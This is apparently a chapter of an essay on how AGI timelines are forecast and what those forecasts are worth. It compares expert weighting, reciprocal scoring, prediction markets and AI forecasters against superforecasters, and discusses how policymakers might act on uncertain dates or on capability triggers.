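### Asking the same panel repeatedly

FRI's LEAP panel makes both near-term and long-term forecasts. Unlike a single survey, it lets FRI see which panelists forecast well as the near-term questions resolve, and whether those who were wrong change their long-term views.

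For example, panelists predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting skill. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public, according to *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. FRI published these forecasts in February 2026, and by July several AI systems had roughly matched the score. Although matching the score is not the same as beating it, all three dates already look too late.

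A record of short-range forecasts can also reward forecasters for underestimating rare events, as a member of the forecasting team Samotsvety explains in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. In every year without one, a forecaster who says 0% gets a slightly better Brier score than one who correctly says 2%. The chance of 30 such years in a row is 55%, so after three decades the forecaster who said 0% would probably have the better record. Similarly, people who mostly answer one-year questions may learn to expect little change, which could mislead them on a 20-year question.

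### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

The organizers of the ice-sheet study weighted their specialists with a procedure named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, which scores each expert's medians and 90% ranges for quantities the organizers already know. Each expert's weight is proportional to:

accuracy score × narrowness score

The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by luck. Over 20 questions, a calibrated expert's 90% ranges should miss the true answer about twice. The narrowness score is higher for tighter ranges.

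| Expert | Misses | Accuracy score | Narrowness score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 2 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 92% |
| Gus | 8 | 0.006 | 3.0 | 1% |
| Hana | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 7% |

The accuracy scores assume that each expert's errors fall evenly above and below the median. Gus gives the narrowest ranges, but the true answer falls outside them far too often. Hana's ranges always contain the true answer, but only because they are too wide. If Farah gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, Gus 90% and Hana 50%, a simple average is 57%, while Cooke's method gives 32%.

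The method is good at finding people who misjudge their own uncertainty. For AI, organizers could ask about chip sales or test results that they know but haven't published. But those questions test knowledge of the present, and a forecaster who answers them badly could still be right about 2040. In FRI's 2022 tournament, accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk, so weighting forecasters by that accuracy would probably have changed the combined estimates very little.

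### Predicting another group's forecast

When the answer to a question will come too late for forecasters to collect a prize, organizers can reward them for predicting what another skilled group will say, a method called reciprocal scoring. If each group expects the other to work hard at finding the truth, its own best estimate of the truth is also a good guess at the other group's answer. Participants then have a reason to think carefully even about forecasts for 2100.

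However, this method rewards forecasters for matching the other group's answer. If a forecaster has good private reasons to put a risk at 30% but expects the other group to say 10%, she does best by answering 10%, and the organizers never learn what she knows. Both groups can also get excellent scores while sharing a mistaken assumption.

People may also be bad at predicting others' forecasts. In FRI's 2022 tournament, which used reciprocal scoring, those most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Reciprocal scoring can make people put more effort into a forecast, but a high score doesn't show that the forecast is correct.

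### Conditional questions

A conditional question can connect a near-term event to a long-term belief. Suppose Ines gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2040. She says she would raise this to 55% if AI can complete a month-long software project by itself by the end of 2028, and lower it to 25% if it can't. She considers the two outcomes equally likely, so her answers are consistent:

0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 25% = 40%

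In 2029, we can check whether Ines has changed her forecast as she said she would. If she still says 40%, she should be able to name other evidence that offset the result. But the result won't show whether 55% and 25% were the right numbers. It is also hard to find events that would change people's minds much. In FRI's study of 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, the best question would have narrowed the typical gap by only 5%.

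Governments would like to use conditional forecasts to choose policies, because a single probability doesn't show what difference a decision would make. But a conditional forecast doesn't necessarily show cause and effect. Forecasters might say AGI is more likely by 2035 if Congress passes a strict AI law, only because Congress is more likely to pass one when AI is advancing quickly.

One solution is to forecast every combination of conditions that might matter. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but not for an AI system. Alexander reports that FRI is testing causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them around late 2025.

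### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, for example $1, if an event happens. A price of 60 cents suggests that traders consider the event about 60% likely, and anyone with a better estimate can make money by trading, which corrects the price. Prediction markets work well for elections and other events that are months away.

Prediction markets work less well for distant events because traders have to wait for their money. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2045 if AGI exists by then, and a trader could earn 5% a year elsewhere. Even if she is certain that AGI will arrive by then, she shouldn't pay more than 40 cents now, because 40 cents invested elsewhere would grow to about $1 in 19 years. A reader who took that price as a probability would think she gave AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2045.

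A market could solve this problem by paying interest on deposits, but traders would still have little reason to correct moderate pricing errors. A trader who sees a price of 50 cents for an event she considers 60% likely expects a 20% profit. That is attractive over one year, but over 19 years it amounts to less than 1% a year.

Markets are also less reliable for forecasting AGI because a winning bet is worth less if AGI makes everyone rich, and nobody can collect if it kills everyone. Traders therefore have an incentive to bet against both outcomes, whatever they believe. Markets are most useful for questions that will be settled within a year or two and whose outcomes won't much change the value of money.

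### AI systems as forecasters

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months. In results up to October 2025, superforecasters still led on ForecastBench by 0.017 Brier points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated the trend and estimated that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

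AI likely matched superforecasters about four months before the central estimate. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the top system, from the company Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results are consistent with equal skill but don't prove it, because a test can miss a small real difference.

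Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which its professional forecasters ("Pros") and AI systems ("bots") answer the same new questions. In spring 2026, ten Pros answered 99 questions that the bots had also received, and their forecasts were hidden from the bots. If an event happens, the bot team's score against the Pros is:

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

If the bots say 60% and the Pros say 65%, for example, the bots score −8. The results so far are in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

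| Season | Top ten bots' average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' summer lead was far too small to be statistically significant, but they still took the top four places in the individual ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots also mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

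Some forecasters have changed their minds about how well AI can forecast. In August 2025, de Neufville thought AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, a bot was leading Metaculus's Summer Cup, and bots held five of the top ten places. He now thinks AI is close to matching the best human forecasters, though he also works with an AI forecasting company.

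### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. The superforecasters gave FRI their answers in July 2024, working mostly alone and with little updating. Superforecasters are more accurate when they discuss questions in teams and revise their answers, as they normally do. The AI systems also answered different questions from the superforecasters, so FRI had to adjust the scores for difficulty. FRI acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

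Good Judgment also objects to ForecastBench's questions. Half are about data series such as stock prices, where AI can easily look up past values. The other half come from prediction markets and similar platforms and should require more judgment, but one of FRI's examples is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), an earlier paper whose system also matched superforecasters on the benchmark, describes ForecastBench as relatively easy. That paper used questions whose answers already existed, so some answers could have leaked into the system's web searches.

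The most serious objection is that AI systems may copy market prices. On the market questions, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the market price they saw. After allowing for the number of tests, none had, and 442 had done worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

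An AI that repeats the market price adds nothing to it, but these results don't show that superforecasters add anything either. Good Judgment points to the Federal Reserve's interest-rate cut in September 2025. Its superforecasters were 100% certain of the cut, while an AI system at times put the probability below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but an overconfident forecaster would also be right most of the time. Metaculus's results are better evidence on whether AI can forecast independently, because the bots couldn't see the Pros' answers.

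None of this shows that AI can forecast its own progress. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year, and it solved one in September.

In principle, AI could become much better at this than people are. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, also from Alexander's blog, suggests that a forecaster who understood AI well enough might know whether AGI is within easy reach. Predicting AGI could then involve less chance than predicting a sports match. This is plausible for predicting whether an AI method will work, but the date also depends on laws and investments that nobody has decided on yet.

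For now, researchers can use AI to test forecasting methods and to keep near-term forecasts up to date.

### The RAND review and independent testing

Language models also wrote most of the first draft of RAND's 2026 review of AGI forecasting. Sarma and colleagues gave outlines to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5, then revised the text over dozens of exchanges. The drafts contained misattributed quotations and references to papers that didn't exist. The researchers checked every reference and found no sign that the errors favored a particular conclusion, but the published review still misdescribes FAOL as requiring deployment.

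In their review, Sarma and colleagues judge AGI forecasting immature because no forecasts of AGI have been resolved, its benchmarks soon stop being useful, and independent researchers haven't tested its most influential models. They rate trends in computing power, investment and the general shift toward earlier predicted dates as robust evidence. They give scaling laws a medium rating and specific dates a low one. The ratings measure how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how well it predicts AGI.

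Sarma and colleagues' high rating for the move toward earlier dates seems generous. Surveys, markets and models have all moved in the same direction, but the people behind them saw the same AI systems and often read each other's work. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters who share social networks can make the same errors.

They recommend that independent teams look for flaws in the models by challenging the main assumptions, changing the inputs and comparing predictions with events. Such a team might have noticed that Cotra had misjudged how fast training methods would improve, which was the biggest error in Biological Anchors.

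Independence matters because companies have an interest in the results. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. They used models from three AI companies to draft a review of AI forecasts, which is a little awkward given that view, though readers can check the review's sources.

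Independent testing could give people reason to trust a model's forecasts of measurable quantities, such as next year's spending or computing power, but not its estimate of how much computing power AGI needs.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast of AGI by 2030 can attract money and talent, which may bring AGI closer. A late forecast can have the opposite effect. Sarma and colleagues give Moore's Law as a precedent. Gordon Moore's observation about chips became a target the industry planned around, and he later called such a target "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies kept up with it because they expected to fall behind if they didn't.

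Even warnings about a technology can speed up its development. Yudkowsky spent years writing about the dangers of AI, but Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

A warning can also prevent the event it predicts, which makes the forecaster look wrong. Suppose Jonas gives an AI disaster a 30% chance. Governments respond with new safety rules that lower the chance to 5%, and no disaster happens. Jonas's Brier score is 0.09. Karin, who said 5% from the start without expecting new rules, gets a much better score of 0.0025, although Jonas may have judged the original danger correctly.

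Jonas could instead forecast the chance of a disaster if governments do nothing. But once they act, nobody can score that forecast. He could also allow for the effect of his own warning. If the true chance is 40% minus half the figure he publishes, the only figure that remains correct after publication is about 27%. He would have to know how governments will respond in order to calculate it.

A forecast can prompt investment or policies that change the outcome it predicted. Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating the investment and policies they assume, as climate scientists do with emissions. Others can then avoid mistaking a successful warning for a failed prediction. The problem is smaller for forecasts of the next few months, because a new law or data center usually takes longer than that to have an effect.

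### Whether to act on uncertain dates

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters have no comparable past events or tested theory to derive them from. Most of this argument also applies to dates for AGI. If a government restricts what companies and researchers may do because of an estimated 20% chance of AGI by 2030, the people affected can't check whether 20% is better supported than 2%.

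Karnofsky replied to a similar skepticism that waiting is also a choice with risks. He compared transformative AI to a slow-motion COVID-19 pandemic, in which every extra year of preparation is valuable. He argued that someone who ignores every hypothesis without an expert consensus will never be among the first to act on an important one, and he accepted some risk of fooling himself for the chance to act early. He also thought that taking the AI hypothesis seriously was the best way to find its flaws, since critics rarely examine an idea that nobody believes.

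The two positions conflict less over cheap measures than over expensive ones. Suppose a plan would prevent $30 billion of damage if transformative AI arrives by 2035, and none otherwise. If the plan costs $1 billion, it is worthwhile when the chance of arrival by then is above about 3%, so forecasters who say 10% and 60% should both support it. If it costs $10 billion, the chance has to be above about 33%, and the decision depends on the kind of probability estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

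The downsides are also hard to estimate. Sarma and colleagues point out that badly designed rules can favor large companies over startups, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. They recommend starting with measures that would be useful whenever AGI arrives, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems.

Another approach is to plan with a broad timeline, which means preparing for the whole range of plausible dates instead of the most likely one. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks implied these chances:

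| Period | Chance of arrival |
|---|---|
| Current US presidential term | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A government that prepared only for the next term would be wrong about the timing in almost two cases out of three. By the later terms, the leading companies, the main AI methods and public opinion could be very different. Plans that depend on today's conditions are therefore better suited to an early arrival of transformative AI, while training researchers or founding an organization can be useful later. A five-year project keeps 80% of its expected value if there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first and makes it useless.

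Some people who expect AI soon argue for putting more effort into preparing for early dates than the probabilities alone suggest, because they think early arrival would be more dangerous and too few people are preparing for it. A broad timeline doesn't settle this, because it gives the probability of each date but not how much preparing for that date would help.

### Acting on triggers instead of dates

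Governments can also tie their actions to observed events. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering plans that assume long timelines once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or once it substantially automates more than half of AI research. In their view, security measures should depend on what AI can do in a laboratory, while help for workers can wait until jobs are lost, provided the government has built the necessary programs in advance.

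People who disagree about dates can still agree on a trigger. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2060 could both support emergency rules that take effect only if AI passes a certain test.

However, Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, without dramatic policy changes. People argue about what a result means once it arrives, and the right response may depend on circumstances nobody foresaw. But a government that hasn't committed in advance can keep finding reasons to wait.

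Fast progress makes triggers less useful because there may not be enough time to respond. Suppose a government starts drafting a law when AI can complete month-long tasks, and wants it in force before AI can complete year-long ones. Going from the first threshold to the second takes 3.6 doublings of the time horizon. If each doubling takes seven months, the government has 25 months. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, it has only 14, so a law that takes 18 months would come four months too late.

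The public may also learn late that a trigger has been reached, since the best evidence on AI research is inside the companies. If the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads kept rising as it did from February to August 2026, it would pass 50% around February 2027. Sarma and colleagues propose a slightly different measure, but this example shows how little warning such a trigger might give.

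Governments can gain time by preparing the law in advance or choosing an earlier trigger. To decide how early the trigger should be, they still have to predict how fast AI will improve after it, but only over a year or two, which is short enough for forecasters to have a track record.
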